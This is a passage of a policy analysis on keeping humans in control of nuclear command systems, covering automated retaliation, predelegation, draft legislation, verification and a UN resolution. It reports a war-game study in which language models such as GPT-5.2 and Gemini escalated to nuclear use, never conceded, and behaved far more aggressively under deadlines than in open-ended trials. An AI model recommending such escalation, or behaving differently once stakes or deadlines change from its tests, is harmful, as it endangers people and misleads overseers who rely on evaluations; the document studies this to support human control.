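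At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. After one side took a nuclear-level step, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In open-ended games it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a fixed final turn it crossed the threshold every time and won three-quarters of them. A missile warning also imposes a deadline, so an AI adviser that seemed cautious in a peacetime trial could recommend something very different once the prompt mentioned that time was running out.

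Payne also built in accidents, in which the simulation sometimes replaced a selected action with a more violent one. Only the side that had made the move was told it was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had selected an extreme action short of all-out war, and the simulation escalated it to all-out war by accident. In the third, Gemini selected all-out war deliberately.

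These games are a poor guide to what real leaders would do, since no human took part. They cannot show whether a president would follow a model's recommendation, ask for another opinion or ignore it. The states were fictional, and some prompts encouraged action, for instance by warning a rising power that its opportunity might not return. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so Payne cannot fully separate its effect from that of the scenario's other details. The deadlines also limited the number of turns, not the time for thinking. The percentages come from only 21 games, and other models could behave differently. Payne adds that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

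Still, the results count against the assumption that a model trained to be helpful and harmless would lean towards restraint in a crisis. A government that planned to use such a model in briefings would need to test it under deadlines first, and the officer presenting its advice would need to know how it behaved in those tests.

### A system that retaliates when communications fail

The second shortcut removes the time problem. Suppose a leader fears a strike that would kill him and destroy his command network. During a crisis, he switches on a system that monitors for nuclear explosions and checks its links to the leadership. If it detects explosions and the links are down, it retaliates.

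How each commitment applies to an automated launch system depends on what people still do after a leader switches it on. In the most automated version, no one has to do anything further. In a second, software sends the launch order but crews still turn their keys. In a third, the authority to launch passes to surviving officers, who decide for themselves, as in the usual account of Russia's Perimeter system.

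| Text | Nobody acts after activation | Software sends the order, crews turn keys | Surviving officers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posture Review, 2022 | Breach | Breach, unless sending the order isn't "critical" | No breach |
| Lima affirmation, 2024 | Arguable | Arguable | No breach |
| Section 1638 | Contrary to the policy if the system uses AI | Arguable if the system uses AI | No breach |
| Senate committee clause, 2026 | Breach on the natural reading | Depends on what "initiate" means | No breach |

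The system would most clearly breach the Posture Review, which requires a human for "executing" the decision "in all cases". The leader's best defence is that he made the decision himself, in advance, and the system only carries it out, but this admits that no human executes it. The Review's requirement also covers decisions to end nuclear use, and nobody can stop the system once the links are down. The fullest version of the system would also breach the shorter sentence in the 2026 national report, as the Arms Control Association quotes it.

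The same defence is much stronger under the Lima affirmation, because the sentence doesn't specify when a human must decide. The reply relies on the words "maintain" and "control". Someone who controls a decision can normally change it when the facts change, but this leader loses that ability at the moment the system becomes able to fire. He also cannot know who attacked, with how many weapons, or whether the attack was deliberate. The reply seems to be the better reading of the affirmation, but the sentence is too short to settle the matter, and a government that wanted the system could defend it without looking absurd.

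Section 1638 applies only if the system uses AI. If it does and nobody acts after activation, the system clearly compromises the principle of "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions. If crews must still turn their keys, it largely satisfies that principle. But the section also protects the checking of communications from command authorities. Those crews would have no way to tell that no commander had sent their order, so a lawyer could fairly argue that the system compromises this safeguard.

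The Senate committee's clause would keep both AI and older automation out of the decision to initiate a launch. It would therefore prohibit a fully automated system with no launch crews, because such a system starts the launch when it determines that its conditions have been met. The leader could claim that he initiated the launch by switching the system on, but that act alone launches nothing, and no launch would follow if the crisis passed. It is less clear whether the clause would prohibit a system that keeps crews in place, because "initiate" might mean turning the keys.

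In a crisis, a leader would probably interpret any unclear wording in a commitment in their own favour, within minutes and in secret. The wording therefore most needs to be clear years earlier, while engineers are still building the system.

### Eisenhower's standing instructions

American presidents have responded to the same fear before by giving launch authority to officers. In 1957 Dwight Eisenhower authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him, and detailed instructions followed in 1959. Schwartz and Horowitz note that presidents from Eisenhower to Ronald Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances.

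The conditions resemble those of the automatic system in that an attack has begun and the link to the leader has failed. In both cases the leader decides in advance because he may not be able to decide later, and a broken cable or a jammed radio could be mistaken for the president's death.

Predelegation differs because it gives an officer the authority to launch rather than setting up an automatic launch. He can wait, try another line or ask whether the reported explosions make sense. How much this helps depends on how firmly his orders bind him. In 2012 the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published notes of a White House meeting held in October 1968. They show that the standing instructions then called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing during an attack, even a conventional one. Lyndon Johnson's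 advisers thought this dangerous, and he approved changes that allowed a more limited response. For years, then, officers had held instructions to strike a country that might have had nothing to do with the attack. Humans would have been in the loop, but the decision to strike both countries had been made long before, by people who could not have known who would attack or how.

No American text adopted since 2022 clearly excludes a standing presidential authorisation for officers to use nuclear weapons. An officer would satisfy the Posture Review's call for a human in the loop. The Review also mentions decisions "by the President", but a standing authorisation is such a decision. The Lima sentence does not specify whose control it means, and Section 1638 and the Senate clause are about machines. A president could therefore restore Eisenhower's instructions and still truthfully repeat every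 pledge the government has made.

The United States has written down a rule against machines making launch decisions, but not one specifying which humans may make them. This gap makes the pledges easier to keep. A leader who fears being killed first can lawfully delegate the decision to an officer instead of a machine, though this carries the old danger that the officer will act too early or on his own initiative.

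### The case for automatic retaliation

Few scholars defend automatic retaliation outright. The best-known exceptions are Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, who published "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" in War on the Rocks in 2019. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the argument, new weapons such as hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and underwater drones leave so little time to respond that a first strike could succeed. An enemy who could disable the command network before the president acted might be tempted to launch one. Lowther and McGiffin conclude that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

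The submarine column in the table supports their argument. No one can make a considered decision in one minute, and requiring a human to decide doesn't make the decision better. A second argument, which the former Soviet colonel Valery Yarynich made for Perimeter, is that assured retaliation lets a leader wait. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed has less reason to launch on a warning that might be false. A system that waits for actual explosions would not have launched during the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, but a frightened president with seven minutes to decide might have.

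The first reply is that the system could fail. Engineers would have almost no real data on nuclear war to train or test it on, and they would have to trust it to work the first time. Crawford warns that an autonomous command system could fail catastrophically if it acted on insufficient or corrupted data. She also points out that nuclear states are adding new technology to networks that are partly decades old, which makes errors more likely. A system that treats lost communications as a sign of attack is especially prone to such errors, because old networks lose communications for ordinary reasons. Requiring the system to detect explosions as well reduces the danger, but an accident or a single terrorist bomb during a network failure could meet both conditions.

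An enemy could also interfere with the system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games played by officers, officials and academics from around the world, in which many teams that were given a cyber weapon against the other side's nuclear command network used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the teams with this weapon went on to launch a nuclear attack. A third party might try to trigger the system to start a war between its enemies.

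Speed makes these errors harder to correct. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a nuclear strike could not be undone.

The United States has a simpler answer to Lowther and McGiffin. Its submarines at sea would survive a first strike, so the difficulty is keeping someone who can give them orders alive and in contact. More airborne command posts, better radios and a clear line of succession address that directly. The case for an automated launch system is stronger for a country with few weapons, no submarines at sea and a neighbour whose missiles could arrive in minutes, but such a country may be less able to build a reliable one.

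### Whether an automated threat would work

Automatic retaliation might also appeal to a leader as a threat, because an opponent can no longer hope that he will lose his nerve once he has publicly handed the decision to a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In the first version, the warning is vague. In the second, he explicitly threatens a nuclear strike on NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe, and either keeps the decision for himself or announces that an AI system will launch automatically.

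The first study, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automated threat rated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. In the automated-threat group, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent in the other group. The automated-threat group also rated the chance of accidental nuclear use 13 percentage points higher.

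In the second study, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, the researchers removed a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

The third study surveyed 117 members of the British Parliament in October 2024. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether Putin or a machine would decide, yet they were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. The researchers suggest that, when a machine was involved, the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates or expected backing down to be easier to justify.

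An MP answering a questionnaire does not have allies calling or missiles in the air. The scenario also removed one of the hardest questions by telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on, when a real government would have to guess. The experiments measured how people react to another country's system when it is used to support an invasion. They did not test how the commanders who owned it would behave, whether it would work, or whether it would deter a first strike, which is the purpose Lowther and McGiffin have in mind.

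But the findings do suggest that a government gives something up when it promises human control, since some leaders could gain from an automated threat. To gain from it, a leader would have to announce the system and persuade others that he had turned it on. The governments he had promised would then know at once that he had broken the 2022 formula. But a system meant only to guarantee retaliation can stay secret, as Eisenhower's instructions did for four decades.

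## How to write and check a stronger commitment

A stronger commitment needs wording that leaves engineers little to interpret when they design the software, and a way for someone outside the chain of command to check that the commitment is being kept.

### The drafting choices

A text that covers only the decision to launch, like the Lima affirmation, is the easiest to agree on, but it leaves out the warning on which that decision depends. Extending the text to cover warning would fix this, but the process would take some minutes longer and the text would probably get fewer votes.

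The gap matters most in countries that might launch before an enemy's missiles land, and China may be becoming one. It has pursued launch-on-warning systems and begun keeping some silo-based missiles at higher readiness, according to a summary of SIPRI's 2026 yearbook in the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026).

A rule on warning works better if it requires human involvement than if it forbids AI. A ban would rule out any help AI could give in reducing false alarms, and the drafter would have to define AI. The same applies to targeting, where software can save planners much work. Planners draft most strike options in peacetime and have months to check a program's suggestions, so requiring an officer to approve each option would add little burden. The burden would be greater in a crisis, when the president asks for a new option within the hour.

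Execution is the simplest stage to regulate because it involves a few visible acts, such as sending a message and turning a key. People already perform those acts, so a rule requiring this would mainly prevent states from later automating them to save on staff or to launch weapons as a last resort when everyone is dead.

Drafters must also decide whether to define human control. Leaving it undefined helps negotiators reach agreement and lets practice change with technology. But someone will eventually have to define it, probably a government lawyer working in secret on a program his department already wants. Adding the word "meaningful" doesn't help much, because it gives no way to test whether the standard has been met. A better definition lists things an inspector could check: who acts, what evidence he can see, whether he can refuse, and what happens if he does nothing. It could also set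 a minimum number of minutes for the decision, but nobody could comply with that if a submarine's missile left the president only one. With any such list, officials may treat the minimum requirements as all they have to do.

A policy clause would lose the fewest votes, but Congress has already passed one in section 1638, and a second would add little. That leaves two binding forms, a funding bar and a prohibition. A prohibition is the better choice, despite the stronger constitutional objections, because it also covers changes that require almost no spending.

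An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider the rule, which is useful when nobody can predict what warning software will do in ten years. But it could also let the rule lapse by accident. For example, a ban that needed yearly renewal would lapse if the annual defence bill failed over an unrelated dispute, as the fiscal 2027 bill might. A permanent law could end up forbidding something useful because of an outdated definition, but Congress could amend it. A permanent law with a compulsory review every five years seems best, since the old wording would stay in force until Congress replaced it.

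A certification requires one official to sign a claim. If the commander of Strategic Command had to sign before new software entered service, his staff would need to find out what the software did, and their inquiry might be more useful than the signature. Yearly reports are weaker because officials tend to copy the last one. Requiring a report each time software takes over a step from a person would give committee staff more reason to read the reports.

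The hardest choice is whether to include a waiver for emergencies. Congress can't foresee every emergency, and a president who believes the law endangers the country may ignore it anyway. A waiver would at least put that decision on the record. But a nuclear attack is the emergency the law is meant to cover, and a general waiver would let a president sign an exception in peacetime and keep it for later use, much as Eisenhower did with his instructions to commanders. A tolerable waiver would apply only when equipment has failed, and nobody could sign it in advance.

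### A redraft of the Senate clause

The Senate committee's text, still unfinished business in mid-November 2026, would prohibit the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A stronger version in plain words might read:

1. A person must decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and must do so after the events that prompt the decision. No machine may decide, whether or not it uses AI, and nobody may set a machine in advance to launch when its sensors report an attack.
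2. Before a warning centre reports an attack to the president, an officer there must examine the sensor data and reach his own assessment. Software may help him, but he must be able to see the data behind its rating.
3. An officer must approve every strike option before it reaches the president. If software chose or ranked the targets, the officer must be able to see what it rejected.
4. A person must send the launch order. The Pentagon may not use software to replace anyone whose action a launch requires on the day this law takes effect. If the people concerned do nothing, nothing launches.
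5. A machine may block an order that it cannot authenticate. Only a person may call off a genuine one.
6. The Pentagon may not buy, install or operate a system that breaks these rules. The law has no expiry date.
7. The commander of Strategic Command must certify that new software for warning, planning or launch complies, and must tell the armed services committees before it enters service.
8. If an attack or a breakdown disables a warning centre, the president may suspend the rule on officers' assessments for up to seven days. He must sign the suspension himself, after the failure, and tell Congress within 48 hours. He may not suspend any other rule.

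| Change to the committee's text | What it would catch | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides after the event | Automatic retaliation that a president switched on beforehand | A last resort if an attack kills the leadership; a serious constitutional objection |
| An officer assesses the warning | A program whose rating goes straight to the president | Perhaps three minutes, and some of the speed AI offers |
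| An officer approves strike options | A list from which a program has dropped the more restrained choices | Planners' time, and slower new options in a crisis |
| A person sends the order, and crews stay | Software that writes and transmits the order; a missile squadron with one officer left | Savings on staff, and freedom to redesign launch centres |
| Machines may block orders but not cancel them | A program that calls off strikes after an apparent ceasefire | Possibly a slower halt if communications are poor |
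| The ban covers operation and has no end date | A free change of settings, or a lapse when a yearly bill fails | An amendment whenever the wording goes out of date |
| Certification and notice | Upgrades that remove a person without Congress noticing | Delay, and a signature that may prove false |
| A narrow waiver | An exception signed in peacetime | No escape from the other rules in a case nobody foresaw |

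The fourth rule protects current crews without stating how many there are, so the public text reveals no secrets. It also keeps today's arrangements in place, good and bad. The second rule applies to warning centres but not to the president's conversations, to limit constitutional objections. It would reduce deference to machines but not end it, since people in Horowitz and Kahn's picture test sometimes dropped an answer they had already reached when they saw advice.

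The first rule would still let a president authorise officers in advance to make launch decisions themselves if he died. It would rule out a standing order that left them no choice, such as the old instruction to strike both the Soviet Union and China regardless of who had attacked. Tighter limits on predelegation to officers would need a separate clause, which would probably meet opposition of its own.

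If the sponsors had to give something up, they should drop the targeting rule first, since peacetime planning leaves plenty of time to catch mistakes. The warning rule is probably the hardest to pass and the most worth keeping, because no statute yet protects the officers at that stage.

### Why another government cannot inspect the software

Until 2020, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases to count missiles and warheads under New START, a treaty that expired in February 2026. Missiles are large, slow to build and hard to move unseen, so an inspector's count is still accurate days later.

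Command software has none of these properties. To judge it, inspectors would need the code, the network layout and the rules for authenticating orders, all of which an enemy could use to plan an attack on the system. Even if a government agreed to share these, it could install a different version after the inspectors left. If the system learned from data, reading its code wouldn't reveal how it would rate an attack unlike anything in its training. Inspectors might see that an officer was present, but they couldn't tell whether he would ever overrule the program.

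National systems also differ too much for a single test, because a procedure designed to check one might make little sense for another. Crawford cites a comparative study that found "no common standards" of performance among them. Crawford also describes the American network as largely a mix of Cold War equipment and newer technology, whereas experts believe China's is more modern.

A foreign government has to settle for evidence that makes a broken promise less likely or easier to discover, such as published procedures. France's Defence Code sets out the country's system of government control over nuclear weapons, including the separation between the people who keep the weapons secure and the people who would use them. France also reports to parliament on the system. In *Guarding the unthinkable*, a policy brief for the European Leadership Network, Berghofer (2025) considers this a good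 example of openness that gives away no national secrets. Britain has no single equivalent document. A Ministry of Defence group appears to audit the British deterrent's vulnerabilities, but little about its work is public.

A government could publish a procedure and ignore it, but that would be riskier than breaking a vague pledge, because hundreds of officers would know their daily work didn't match the published rules.

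It would also help for China and the United States to exchange definitions. They don't yet use the same name for AI in their official texts or agree on what it means to control a decision. Their new dialogue could start with hypothetical cases. Each side would say whether it thinks a president breaks the Lima affirmation by switching on automatic retaliation, or by acting on a program's warning that no officer has reviewed. Each would learn what the other thinks it has promised, without having to describe its own network.

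### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe system is one whose parts can break without causing a catastrophe. In 1958 the US Air Force used the term for an arrangement in which bombers could take off on alert but would continue to their targets only if they received a specific instruction. Berghofer uses the term more broadly for safeguards against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken nuclear use. A fail-safe review checks whether those safeguards still work as threats and equipment change.

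The United States is the only nuclear-armed state known to have carried out comprehensive reviews of this kind, and Congress ordered both. An independent commission conducted the first between 1990 and 1992, and Congress received the results in a classified briefing. According to Berghofer, there is evidence that this review led the Navy to add coded control devices to its submarines' Trident missiles in the late 1990s.

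Congress ordered the second review in section 1644 of the fiscal 2022 NDAA, citing new threats in "the cyber, space, and information warfare domains". The reviewers finished shortly before Trump took office in January 2025. As of October 2025, his administration had said nothing publicly about the review or about acting on its findings, and Berghofer assumed that Congress had not yet been briefed. The public record shows roughly who carried out the review, but not whether the reviewers found software doing a job that an officer used to do.

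Both sets of reviewers were semi-independent, meaning that they had access to secret information but did not belong to the nuclear organisations they examined. A command system is unlikely to get any closer to outside inspection than this. Foreign governments benefit only indirectly, because they learn that a review took place but not what it found.

A fail-safe review doesn't necessarily favour human control. The first commission had to assess both protection against unauthorised use and the "timely, reliable execution" of authorised orders. A reviewer focused on the second aim could easily recommend more automation.

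Congress could correct for this by adding a question to the next review about which steps software has taken over from people since the last one. It could also set a regular interval between reviews, so that thirty years do not pass again, and a deadline for briefing the committees. A short public summary of each review would let allies and rivals compare it with the previous one.

Berghofer suggested that the United States, Britain and France describe their safeguards in a joint paper for the NPT. She thought American participation unlikely and could not promise that Russia or China would do the same. French officials see their system as a special case and tend to avoid the term "fail-safe", but these differences need not matter if France answers the same questions as the other two countries.

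### The UN resolution

The broadest international text so far is Mexico's UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Reaching Critical Will lists the eight states that had voted against it in committee: Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which puts China, India and Pakistan among the abstainers.

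In the resolution, the UN General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The demand covers warning and transmission as well as the launch decision, and older automation as well as AI. It is broader than anything Congress has enacted but less precise, because the text defines none of its terms and "oversight" could describe an officer who watches a system and can stop it. Although it uses the word "demands", the resolution is not legally binding.

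The Assembly also urges nuclear-armed members of the NPT to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It then urges them to tell relevant forums how they apply those policies, as far as national security allows. A government that did so would give foreign observers the published procedures they now mostly lack.

In France's *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025), the three Western nuclear powers complain that the resolution neglects AI's potential benefits. That is a weak reason to vote against a principle they restate in the next sentence. The resolution does mention that AI could help verify disarmament, though not that it could help with early warning, as these governments expect. They may also have disliked the forum, or the Assembly's repeated references to eliminating nuclear weapons. Russia's objection to undefined terms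 may partly explain its vote.

States without nuclear weapons had doubts too. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an unofficial machine transcript, Japan said it abstained because the text needed a better balance between AI's risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text neglected the issues specific to ensuring human control of nuclear weapons and did not explain concretely how the follow-up should work. Egypt also voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the text's original ambition in an effort to win over nuclear states that still voted against it or abstained.

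The Egyptian complaint is a warning for anyone drafting a successor. Mexico softened the text without gaining the support of any nuclear-armed state, so softening it further may not win any either. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) identifies the same obstacles: rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. India told the disarmament committee on 19 October that it espouses "the principle that the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). This is slightly weaker than its February promise that such decisions "will remain" under human control. Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said his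 country was promoting an initiative to stop AI from making decisions on the use of weapons of mass destruction, according to Luna's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026). The outcome of any vote on a second resolution is unconfirmed.

UN members also discussed military AI more generally in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that this was the first such meeting under UN auspices, but states met for an "informal exchange", not to negotiate a rule.

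### A declaration by the five, or a code for everyone

The NPT Review Conference of April and May 2026 was a missed opportunity to agree on a common sentence about human control. The United States, Russia and France had each affirmed human control in a national report, so delegates could have built on those promises. But the conference president withheld the final document because members could not agree on how to address Iran's nuclear programme and the US-Israeli war on Iran. The Arms Control Association does not list AI among the causes of the failure. Any text delegates drafted on the subject has no standing as agreed language.

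The five recognised nuclear states could still issue their own declaration, as they did on nuclear war in January 2022. It could be legally binding without a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had legally bound itself by publicly stating that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests. Such a statement is binding only if the government intends it to be, so the declaration would have to state that intention. Governments that have kept their pledges political for four years would probably resist stating it more than they would resist the promise itself.

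The five states could most easily agree on a declaration that covers only the launch decision, since all of them have affirmed human control of it in some form. The declaration would go further than existing commitments if it changed Lima's "need to maintain" to "will maintain" and added that the decision must come after the events that prompt it. Under the second change, Russia would have to consider whether its Perimeter system complies, which depends on whether officers still make the final choice.

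Relations among the five were poor in 2026. At the conference the United States proposed multilateral talks on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. China's disarmament chief replied that his country had "no interest", and Russia's deputy foreign minister later said the conditions for serious dialogue were lacking. In Shenzhen in November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a nuclear dialogue. This provides a new opening, but Britain and France were not there.

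A declaration by the five would also leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Crawford's proposed code of conduct would be open to states with and without nuclear weapons, so Israel could join without admitting that it has any. A code could also cover the five NATO countries whose aircraft would deliver American nuclear bombs in wartime. Crawford notes that each of them has its own command system for this, and a pledge by nuclear-armed states alone doesn't obviously cover those systems.

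Crawford's model is the Hague Code of Conduct, a non-binding 2002 agreement under which states give notice of missile and rocket launches and report yearly on their policies. The reporting is most worth copying, because a government that must describe its safeguards each year has to explain why the description changed. But the precedent is also discouraging, since China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have long stayed outside the Code. She also cites research that found fatigue with confidence-building measures in many nuclear states.

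### Objections to a firmer text

A government may prefer to keep its rivals unsure whether retaliation would be automatic, and the surveys of British voters and MPs suggest that automated threats have some effect.

The United States has publicly promised human control since 2022, so it has little of this ambiguity left to lose. An enemy would still not know what a surviving president would order. Ambiguity is more valuable to a country with a small arsenal, but rivals who suspect it has an automatic system may build one in response. Both sides would then be at risk from an error in either system.

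Officials worry more about secrecy. An attacker could learn from a definition of human control which officers matter, how many must agree and how long they need. That is a good reason to leave staffing numbers and minimum times out of the public text, although only people with clearances could then check them. The text can still define human control, because a requirement such as "an officer must examine the sensor data" reveals nothing an enemy couldn't learn from published accounts of NORAD.

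The last objection is that Congress would be banning something nobody plans to do. This is largely true of the Senate committee's text, since no American official has proposed letting a machine choose nuclear war. Such a ban is still a useful precaution that takes little effort, and Congress will find it easier to pass before a contractor or a military command has a program to defend. But it could do harm if members who vote for it conclude that they have dealt with the subject.

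The complaint doesn't apply to rules on warning, strike options and sending the order, where software could gradually take over without anyone proposing a machine that starts wars. Those rules would restrict things the armed forces may want, so they would meet real opposition. A sponsor would have to convince commanders that software could still sort the data, rate the threat and draft the options, as long as an officer could see the evidence and had the power to disagree.
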